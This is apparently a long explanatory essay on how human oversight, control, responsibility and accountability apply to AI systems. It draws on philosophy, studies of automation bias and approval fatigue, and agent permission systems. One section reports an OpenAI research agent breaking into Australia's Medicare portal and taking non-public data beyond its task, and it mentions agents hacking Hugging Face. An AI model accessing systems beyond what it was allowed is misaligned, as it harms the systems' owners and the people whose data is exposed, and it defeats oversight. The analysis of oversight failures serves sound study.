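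To explain why the duty to answer remains even when someone has acted well, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but cannot, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, once the driver has failed to protect a pedestrian, his duty to protect pedestrians becomes a duty to answer to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people owe one another after such accidents, not as a conclusive argument. The parents seem entitled to question the driver in a way that they are not entitled to question a bystander, and Kiener's account explains this difference better than an appeal to ordinary decency. A critic could use decency to explain why walking away is callous, but decency would also require a kind word from a bystander.

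With AI, many people can meet the condition at once. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened if either the software or the tyres had been different. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and so may be the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it. Kiener therefore thinks that the real difficulty with AI is too much responsibility rather than a gap.

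An abundance of responsibility may feel much like a responsibility gap to a victim if everyone involved refers them to somebody else. Kiener suggests that those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that victims might approach them first. But this requires knowing who contributed more, which Chiodo and colleagues expect to be difficult. Baum and colleagues call deciding the order of demands a tractable governance problem, but they do not say how to solve it.

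Strict answerability also leaves part of the responsibility gap open. It identifies people who owe an answer but does not enable them to give a good one. If a doctor cannot explain an AI diagnosis, making her answerable for it does not help her explain it, so the gap in moral accountability that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe remains. Strict answerability also does not identify anyone to blame when everyone took care, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

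### When the agenda fails

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which anticipatory oversight can break down. The table applies them to the professor's correspondence agent.

| Failure | Example | Who must answer for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor never writes down that students have a claim on her time | The professor |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the system turns it into a rule to accept any message containing the word "student" | The provider |
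| Compliance | The agenda forbids sending manuscripts outside the group, and the agent sends one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices that most of the refusals went to students | The professor if she did not read the records, or the provider if they were unreadable |

Telling these failures apart takes evidence. If students complain that they cannot get a meeting, the professor may have left them out of the agenda, or the system may have misread it. A dated copy of the agenda would show what she had written. Telling a translation failure from a compliance failure is harder, because it may require access to the system's internals, which only the provider has. Baum and colleagues accept that both can look like an ordinary malfunction with no clear fault. They also set aside cases with several principals or several interacting agents, so their account does not yet cover a case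 where the professor's agent delegates a hotel booking to another company's agent.

One objection to their account concerns moral luck, where people's responsibility seems to depend on things outside their control. Suppose two professors write equally careful agendas, and neither thinks to mention students in distress. Only one has such a student that term, and her agent turns the student away. In hindsight, people could easily judge her agenda inadequate and so treat bad luck as a fault. Baum and colleagues reply that both professors are answerable for what their agents do, however things turn out, and that luck should affect only the kind of answer they must give. The unlucky professor can offer the excuse that she could not reasonably have been expected to foresee the case.

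This reply protects her from unfair blame if the people judging her consider what she knew when she wrote the agenda. It does not make the two professors' situations equal, because only one of them has a harm to explain. Baum and colleagues concede that their account redistributes luck without eliminating it, and they hold that accepting some luck is part of having a role.

Another objection is that "oversight theatre" can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues admit that their account does not prevent this illusion, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. On their account, a real agenda contains reasons and exceptions, a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions, and a principal remains answerable whatever paperwork she has completed.

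They require the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes, and the professor could test this more directly by giving students higher priority, running the agent on last month's messages and checking whether it refuses students less often. If nothing changes, the agenda is not controlling the agent. But she has little reason to run the test if nobody ever questions her, and a student can question her only after finding out that an agent following her agenda declined the meeting.

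## Accountability and how it differs from oversight and responsibility

Suppose the student does find out, and writes to the professor to ask why an agent turned her away. The professor might send a careful explanation, two lines or nothing. Whether the professor is accountable to the student depends on whether she has to answer, and on what can happen to her if her answer is poor.

### An actor and a forum

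Much of the research on accountability for AI builds on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about EU institutions. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum need not have given the actor the job. For example, a court can question a radiologist it did not hire.

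By this definition the student alone is a weak forum, because the professor has no obligation to answer her questions. If the university has a complaints procedure that lets the head of department question the professor and make her switch the agent off, the professor is accountable to the head of department for how she uses the agent.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Other scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. For Bovens, the forum doesn't have to impose consequences, so one that hears a good explanation and does nothing has still held someone to account. He also avoids the word "sanctions", because some forums can lead to consequences without punishing anyone themselves. In many countries an ombudsman has no power to punish but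 often gets people redress, and an audit office may only expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister.

Informal consequences count too, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Including them is realistic, since a student who posts the refusal online may well get an answer sooner than one who files a complaint. But it also makes the limits of the definition less clear, because almost anyone can do a little damage to a reputation.

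Accountability requires more than transparency. A hospital that publishes its CT tool's error rates is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can examine the figures and demand an explanation. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, borrow a contrast from an earlier review by Wieringa, in which transparency means "see for yourself how it works" and accountability means "let me tell you how it works, and why". Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, add that transparency itself depends on accountability, because a promise to be open has little effect unless somebody can hold the company to account for breaking it.

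Asking patients for their views before buying the tool is not accountability in Bovens's sense either, because there is no conduct to justify yet. A forum can monitor an actor throughout, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows, but the actor essentially accounts for its conduct afterwards. Oversight can change a decision while someone is still making it.

### Preconditions, features and goals

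Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to AI. They think accountability requires three conditions. First, the parties must recognise each other's authority, so that the actor accepts that it owes the forum an answer. Second, the forum must be able to interrogate the actor from outside. Third, the arrangement must limit the actor's power by letting the forum monitor and evaluate how the actor uses it.

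Any particular case of accountability then has seven features, which correspond to seven questions. The table gives Novelli and colleagues' own example of a bank loan and adds one for the CT tool. ("Agent" here means whoever has to answer, not an AI agent.)

| Feature | Question | Bank that scores loan applicants | Hospital that uses the CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | In what field? | Lending | Emergency radiology |
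| Range | About what? | The algorithm that rates creditworthiness | The decision to let the tool file its own reports |
| Agent | Who answers? | The bank | The hospital |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer | A health regulator |
| Standard | By what measure? | Whether the data were discriminatory | Whether the hospital knew of the tool's weaknesses and guarded against them |
| Process | How? | The customer requests an explanation | The regulator inspects after a missed bleed |
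| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revised decision | Possibly an end to automatic filing |

Changing one entry tends to change others. If the patient's family takes the hospital to court, the standard becomes the law of negligence and the likely result is damages. The hospital may have to answer to both forums, as well as to a professional board and a newspaper, each with its own standard of conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes". Novelli and colleagues warn that it can produce a surplus of accountability, in which procedures pile up inefficiently, just as unclear roles can leave nobody accountable.

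They also list four goals that policymakers may have in mind when they demand accountability:

- Compliance binds the agent to legal, ethical or technical standards.
- Report ensures that someone records the agent's conduct, so that the agent can explain it to the forum.
- Oversight means examining the evidence and evaluating the conduct.
- Enforcement determines what the agent must bear as a result.

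Policymakers can pursue one goal of accountability without the others. For example, a rule that requires documentation without setting a penalty supports reporting but not enforcement. Novelli and colleagues expect that policies that apply before any harm occurs will emphasise compliance and preliminary checks, while policies that respond to harm will emphasise explanation and consequences.

Although oversight is on this list, only some of it is part of accountability. A regulator's evaluation of a hospital is, but a radiologist's check of the CT tool is not, because the tool cannot justify itself or face consequences. Novelli and colleagues put both kinds of oversight under the same heading, giving judicial review as one example and the human overseer of the EU AI Act as another. Both kinds involve looking for evidence that something is wrong, but the overseer examines people in the first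 and a machine in the second.

### A virtue and a mechanism

People also use "accountable" as a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act transparently, fairly and responsively, from accountability as a mechanism, the relationship between actor and forum. The virtue sense is more common in American writing, and the mechanism sense in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European writing. Melvin Dubnick found that 50 to 70 bills before the US Congress in each two-year term from 2001 to 2006 had "accountability" in the title, though the word hardly appeared again in most of them.

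The virtue of accountability and the obligation to answer to others can exist separately. A small company may disclose every fault in its software although nobody could force it to, while another may resent every question from a regulator but still have to answer. The virtue is harder to measure because people disagree about what it demands. Bovens cites a debate around 1940 in which Herman Finer thought a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government, while Carl Friedrich thought it was responsiveness to what the public needed.

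The distinction matters for AI because policy documents often treat accountability as a quality that systems should have. Novelli and colleagues accept this as one legitimate use of the word, meaning that a system has clear goals and a clear division of roles around it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it makes the technology answerable and draws attention away from its developers, owners and operators. They seem right about the mechanism, since a program can produce a log or an explanation for a forum, but fining it would achieve nothing.

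### Three ways oversight and accountability connect

Oversight can supply evidence for accountability. If a regulator asks what the hospital knew about missed bleeds, the clinical safety officer's monthly figures can show when the CT tool's accuracy fell and what the hospital did in response. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for applications of large language models, matches each party with the records it can use to account for its actions. The company that built the model has evaluation reports, the application's developer has logs, the organisation using it has audit trails, and the professional has review notes and a sign-off. The review also found that writers often call for human oversight without stating which human reviews what, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. Such a vague arrangement will leave few useful records. Even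 when the records are good, accountability also requires an explanation. The officer's figures may show twelve missed bleeds in March, but someone still has to explain why the hospital kept using the tool in April.

Holding an organisation to account can itself be a form of oversight. An audit of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme Medicare, examined how quickly it told the privacy regulator about data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported 117 of 165 breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. Because the audit covered seven financial years, it revealed a pattern that one late report could not have shown. The audit was oversight of people rather than of an AI system, but a regulator who reviews how a hospital runs its CT tool, and can make the hospital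 stop, also has some power over the tool.

Overseers can also be accountable for how they oversee. A clinical director might ask the senior radiologist why she audited only scans from the day shift, when tired doctors at night were more likely to miss the tool's errors. The question would be fair even if the tool had made no mistakes, because it is about her conduct. Such questions may make people more careful, but not always better at their work. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by León and colleagues in which people under pressure to account for themselves took longer over decisions, and did worse when their AI partner performed better. The participants were working with an AI rather than overseeing one, so the result only suggests that overseers might react the same way.

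The safety officer's monthly figures could be used to assess the tool, to let a regulator monitor the hospital, and to ask the officer why she did not raise the alarm sooner. The last use gives her a reason to record less or to make a bad month sound better than it was. A hospital that judges her work by her figures should therefore have someone else check a sample of them.

### Whether an overseer lowers the barriers

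Many people expect a human in the loop to make it clear who is accountable. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as one of five main technologies that other researchers propose as aids to accountability. Those researchers argue that it ensures safety and reduces ambiguity about who is answerable. One way to test this is to ask how an overseer affects the four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 and later updated for machine learning with Cooper and colleagues.

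The barrier of many hands arises because so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to find those whose faulty actions caused a harm. Machine learning has made this harder, since one group may choose the data, another the type of model and a third the version that performed best, often starting from a model that a different company trained for general use. An overseer adds one more person, and because she is the last and most visible, a forum in a hurry may stop its inquiry with her. Cooper and colleagues prefer audits at each stage of development to a single check at the end, because such audits could link a harm to the stage that produced it. Several overseers who keep good records may therefore make it easier to find who was at fault, while a single overseer who signs off the result probably makes it harder.

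"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some error is normal. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 percent accurate. If it misclassifies a tumour, the developer can say this was one of the expected errors.

An overseer who counts errors can test that excuse. At 94 percent accuracy, one would expect 60 errors in 1,000 images. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 7.5. A month with 90 errors is four standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is a poor explanation and someone should find out what has changed. In this case, the overseer does lower the barrier by counting. Counting does not address the 60 expected errors, but a forum can ask the people who decided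 that 94 percent was good enough to explain why.

Blaming the computer is a barrier to accountability because people who have found a technical explanation tend to overlook the humans behind it. Developers of machine learning can also blame chance. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order of the training examples made a tumour-detection model perform surprisingly differently. A missed tumour can then look like bad luck, although people chose which version of the model to release. Appointing a human overseer makes it harder to blame the computer, since a person had the job of checking, but that person may then become the scapegoat instead.

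Cooper and colleagues connect this danger with the remaining barrier, ownership without liability. Technology companies claim strong property rights in their systems while denying liability for the harm those systems do. Some cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits, and some blame the human in the loop for misusing a product whose interface was unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat" and give accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example. An overseer adds to this barrier if her presence gives the owner someone to blame. To avoid such scapegoating, Bagave and colleagues want everyone who contributes to an AI-assisted medical decision to be jointly accountable for it. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm. Liability differs from accountability, because a company can pay damages without explaining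 anything.

The human in the loop that Bagave and colleagues describe therefore makes it clearer whom to ask, but does less to help anyone get an answer. Appointing an overseer does not give a hospital the right to inspect its supplier's records. Without that right, the overseer may be the easiest person to question but the least able to give an explanation.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

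In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Australia's Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After trying another Australian health agency's data without success, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was running on a model for internal use only, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

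| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
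| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach at the United Nations | 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI discovered late, through asynchronous oversight, that its agent had entered the agency's portal. It found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after learning that its agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not tell the agency for at least 29 days after the security team had written up the breach.

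The delay mattered because Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about. The vulnerability was still there in mid-September, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had taken the same five days to confirm the problem, it would have known by 17 August. Kwon conceded at the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

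Part of the delay was on the Australian side. The email went unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach people who could respond on behalf of the government. A forum needs a way to receive such messages and someone with the authority to act on them. It may also need its own evidence. The assurance that the agent had not obtained patients' records came from OpenAI's review, and the agency had to start its own investigation from that assurance.

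Once the government knew, the process began to resemble the one Bovens describes. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the late notice. The parliamentary inquiry questioned Kwon in public, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The government set up a task force, and the case has strengthened its plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI also had to apologise publicly, which is an informal consequence in Bovens's sense.

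OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes how the company intends "to take accountability", partly by helping Australia develop ways to disclose and respond to such incidents. This is accountability as a virtue. Under accountability as a mechanism, other people hold the actor to account whether or not the actor is willing. Kwon's promises to the inquiry included more monitoring during training, a review of tests going back to November 2025, and immediate notification of anyone affected. The first two would help OpenAI find breaches, but only notification would bring them before an outside forum. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would give companies less choice about when to report.

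The Australian government then had to give an account of its own. The emails and text messages became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and a minister tabled them in parliament. Without her request, the public would have much less evidence of the unread email and the nine days.

### The four relations compared

The table compares oversight, control, responsibility and accountability. Responsibility has several senses, so its entries distinguish duties from blame.

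| | Who holds it | Toward whom | Over what | When | Can the holder delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People with the assigned job of monitoring and intervening | Whoever assigned the job, on behalf of those at risk | An AI system in use and its effects | Before, during or after a decision | Yes, though whoever delegates it should check that someone does it |
| Control | Anyone with the power to start, constrain, change or stop the system | Nobody in particular, since it is a power over a system | What the system does | Whenever the person can use the power | Yes, by handing over the means, such as a password or a stop button |
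| Responsibility | Anyone with a duty, or who caused or deserves blame for an outcome | Those to whom the duty is owed or whom the outcome harmed | A task or an outcome | Beforehand as a duty, afterwards as blame | A task, often; blame for one's own past conduct, no |
| Accountability | An actor with an obligation to explain | A particular forum | The actor's own conduct, including how the actor supervised others | Mainly afterwards | The explaining, yes; the obligation, only if the forum accepts someone else |

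Altman's absence from the inquiry illustrates the last entry. He could send Kwon to explain the breach, but OpenAI still had to answer for it. If OpenAI had hired an outside firm to watch its agents, the inquiry could also have asked how it chose the firm and whether it read the firm's reports.

Someone can control an AI system without having any of the duties that people associate with oversight. The stranger who impersonated an agent's owner and ordered the agent to delete its files had control for as long as it obeyed him. He had no duty to oversee it and would not have to explain himself to anyone unless someone identified him, but he was still responsible for the damage. OpenAI was in a somewhat similar position between June and September. It bore at least causal responsibility for a breach its agent had caused, but no Australian forum knew there was anything to ask about.

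A reviewer can oversee an AI system diligently without being accountable to anyone. Suppose a contractor reads every report from the CT tool and corrects the bad ones, but nobody at the hospital looks at her notes. She has oversight, control and a duty to do the work well. If a court could question her after a death, she is accountable to it even if it has never called her, because Bovens requires only that a forum could question her and that she could face consequences. If no court, employer or professional body could ever do so, she is not accountable, however strict her conscience, and Novelli and colleagues hold that being accountable only to oneself is not accountability. Her patients may be just as safe for now, but if she gradually comes to miss the same bleeds as the tool, nobody else would have reason to notice.

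Conversely, a hospital's chief executive may have to answer for the CT tool without ever having watched it work. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountable actor may be someone who did not directly cause the harm but holds a senior position or can explain it. The chief executive did not miss the bleed and may not deserve blame for it. Even if she truthfully says she never saw the scan, the regulator can still ask whom she appointed to watch the tool, how much time they had for it, and what she did when they reported that it was missing small bleeds.

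## What overseers catch and who is blamed

When a chief executive tells a regulator that she appointed people to watch the CT tool, she is assuming that they can recognise its mistakes. Researchers usually test this assumption by giving people bad advice from a computer and counting how often they reject it. Other experiments examine whom people blame after a harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

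An overseer can accept a bad output or object to a good one, and trying harder to avoid one mistake tends to produce more of the other. Signal detection theory measures both kinds of mistake at once. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a 2024 article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker that applies the theory to human oversight.

Suppose the CT tool produces 1,000 reports, of which 10 are wrong. The overseer objects to 80 percent of the wrong reports and 10 percent of the correct ones.

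| | 10 wrong reports | 990 sound reports |
|---|---|---|
| She objects | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| She accepts | 2 misses | 891 correct acceptances |

Only 8 of her 107 objections, about 7 percent, are right. This can happen even if she is careful, because there are so many sound reports that a low rate of mistaken objections still adds up. Colleagues who get so many false alarms may start to ignore her.

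Whether she makes patients safer depends on what happens when she objects. If the scan goes to a second reader, catching 8 errors takes 99 unnecessary readings. If her view replaces the tool's, the hospital goes from 10 wrong reports to 101, the 2 she missed and the 99 she introduced. She would then do more good than harm only if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than 12 times as bad as the ones she introduced.

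The theory also separates an overseer's ability to tell wrong reports from sound ones from her readiness to object. A common measure of the ability is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Her *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. Someone who objected to sound and wrong reports equally often would score 0. The next table keeps *d′* at 2.12 and changes only how suspicious she has to be before she objects.

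| Readiness to object | Errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.5 | 313 | 3% |
| As in the example | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Low | 4.2 | 10 | 30% |

Telling her to be more critical may only move her up this table. Better images, more time or training could improve *d′* itself.

Judging whether an overseer caught an error requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A later scan may show that a bleed was missed, but there may be no agreed answer about whether a hiring decision was unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. Two conscientious overseers could therefore disagree about an applicant, and nobody could establish which of them was right.

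### A diagnostic aid that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system breaks down. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96 percent, but it was right 90 percent of the time in the first ten trials, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and it was always wrong in the last ten. As a further sign of malfunction, the sound and the picture on the screen in those last trials came from different recordings.

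The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have agreed with it in about 42 percent of cases. Afterwards only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

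Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and they hope that committing to a correct judgement will lead people to defend it. But in the last block this group scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers were as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they still had the skill but often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

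Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do either better than the AI alone or no worse than the person alone. When the AI was good, the participants failed the first standard, scoring 81 percent while the AI alone scored 90. They failed the second in every later block. They did better than the failing AI, so their oversight was of some use, but they would have done better still working without the AI.

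The trial was small, and real malfunctions are seldom as abrupt or complete as those it tested. Reliability always fell in the same order, and the mismatched sound and picture make the last block hard to interpret. Still, the participants worked in a quiet room with no other patients to see, which are better conditions than most overseers have.

Any larger effect on patients would depend on who else is monitoring the system. If a system were 96 percent accurate, the chance of four or more errors in ten independent cases would be below 1 in 2,000. So a hospital that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses, which the doctors did not have, could have become suspicious in the second block. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and suppliers to share the work of finding malfunctions.

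### Bad advice in other trials

Doctors in other experiments have also followed bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed cases with help from a language model. Those who received flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received sound ones, although all had training in AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Explaining the AI's output with marked images did not significantly reduce this effect.

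Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Some doctors may be more prone to it than others, and the order of information may matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before judging for themselves. The opposite happened in the last block of the heart-sound trial. The tasks differ, and the results may conflict because a doctor who has already struggled with a hard recording is glad of any second opinion. Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation is therefore not yet a proven safeguard.

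Earlier research gives a mixed picture. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

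The second of these figures might encourage a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, but the first should worry a hospital deciding whether to put a doctor in charge of a tool that already works. Gaube and colleagues rank three achievements of oversight by how demanding they are: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The average result in the review falls short of synergy, but an overseer who can take over in an emergency may still be well worth having.

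### Biased advice

Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons for requiring human oversight in hiring and lending. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. The résumés in the comparison were about equally strong, and the names and memberships on them indicated each candidate's race.

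Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. This happened whether the advice matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so participants were not just using the AI to justify a preference they already had. They could still be swayed even if they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

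The discrimination in this experiment appears only when someone counts choices across many applicants, as a systemic overseer might. The candidates were about equally qualified, so no single choice was clearly wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on a European Commission team, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

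Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by following its advice. The advice still affected their choices. Without it, participants slightly preferred women. With the fair AI they showed no gender preference, and with the generic AI they preferred men. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, because participants overrode its advice partly to suit their own preferences.

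Wilson's participants accepted most of the advice, and Gaudeul's resisted much of it. In signal detection terms, the two groups differed in their readiness to object, but neither was good at judging which advice to object to. An employer who knew only that the professionals often overruled the AI might wrongly think that oversight was working.

Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotypes. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, which training individuals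 will do little to change.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval fatigue can be severe among users of AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

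Anthropic compared people with an automated check that it wanted to make the default. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone. The testers knew that their own code was not at risk, which may have made them careless. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Judging the check requires its false alarm rate as well.

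People do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

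The rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the agent was running. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. With four rules each, there must have been 35 people in this group and 245 excessive actions in all, so about 60 percent went through. Among people who had to review every action, roughly 40 percent did.

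That is far from safe, but it is much better than the 86 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers let through. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, though, and these concerned everyday matters such as money and messages, which people can judge without reading code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points in the same direction. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. (Some reports fall under both headings.)

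Asking the reviewer less often can therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, and that a system that sends everything to a reviewer may let more harm through than one that selects what to send. To illustrate with Anthropic's rates, suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions. One filter sends the reviewer 20 requests, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer is fresh and catches 17 percent of those 8, they stop 1.4 on average. Another filter sends 200 requests, including all 10 dangerous ones. If the reviewer is catching only 5 percent by the time those arrive, they stop 0.5 on average. In both cases, more than 8 of the 10 get through on average, which suggests that the filter should block the worst actions itself.

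How carefully people review a request also seems to depend on what it covers. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, so the rates do not measure how many errors users catch, but they do suggest that people read plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns against software that learns from past approvals, because someone who has clicked "yes" fifty times may just be tired or behind schedule.

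*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which overseeing agents that operate graphical interfaces helped people avoid manipulative designs in those interfaces, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The same paper cites Li and colleagues, who found that people rarely notice when someone has compromised the agent and is using it to deceive them.

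### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers can lose skill as well as attention. To judge an agent's work, a person needs expertise, critical thinking and an understanding of the situation, all of which people maintain by doing the work themselves. When an agent does the work and people only approve it, they become less able to oversee it over time. This extends Bainbridge's older point about automation, that operators lose practice at the tasks they must take over in a crisis.

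Developers often train models on human approval, which can create a feedback loop even if nobody intends it. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, and the next model's users will scrutinise its output even less. This loop is so far a prediction, and a developer could interrupt it by checking approvals against independent evidence of quality.

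The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports on 19 experienced Polish doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they later performed without it. The fall is large, but comparing two periods cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients. The doctors also used the AI to aid their own examinations, so the result is only indirect evidence about people who approve an agent's steps.

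Mitchell and colleagues accept that present tools are partly at fault and that better interfaces, explanations and logs would help. But an explanation helps only someone with the energy and knowledge to assess it, and it can be wrong or can itself persuade the overseer. Explanations did not protect the 457 clinicians, for example. Overseers also need regular practice and shorter shifts, which better interfaces cannot provide.

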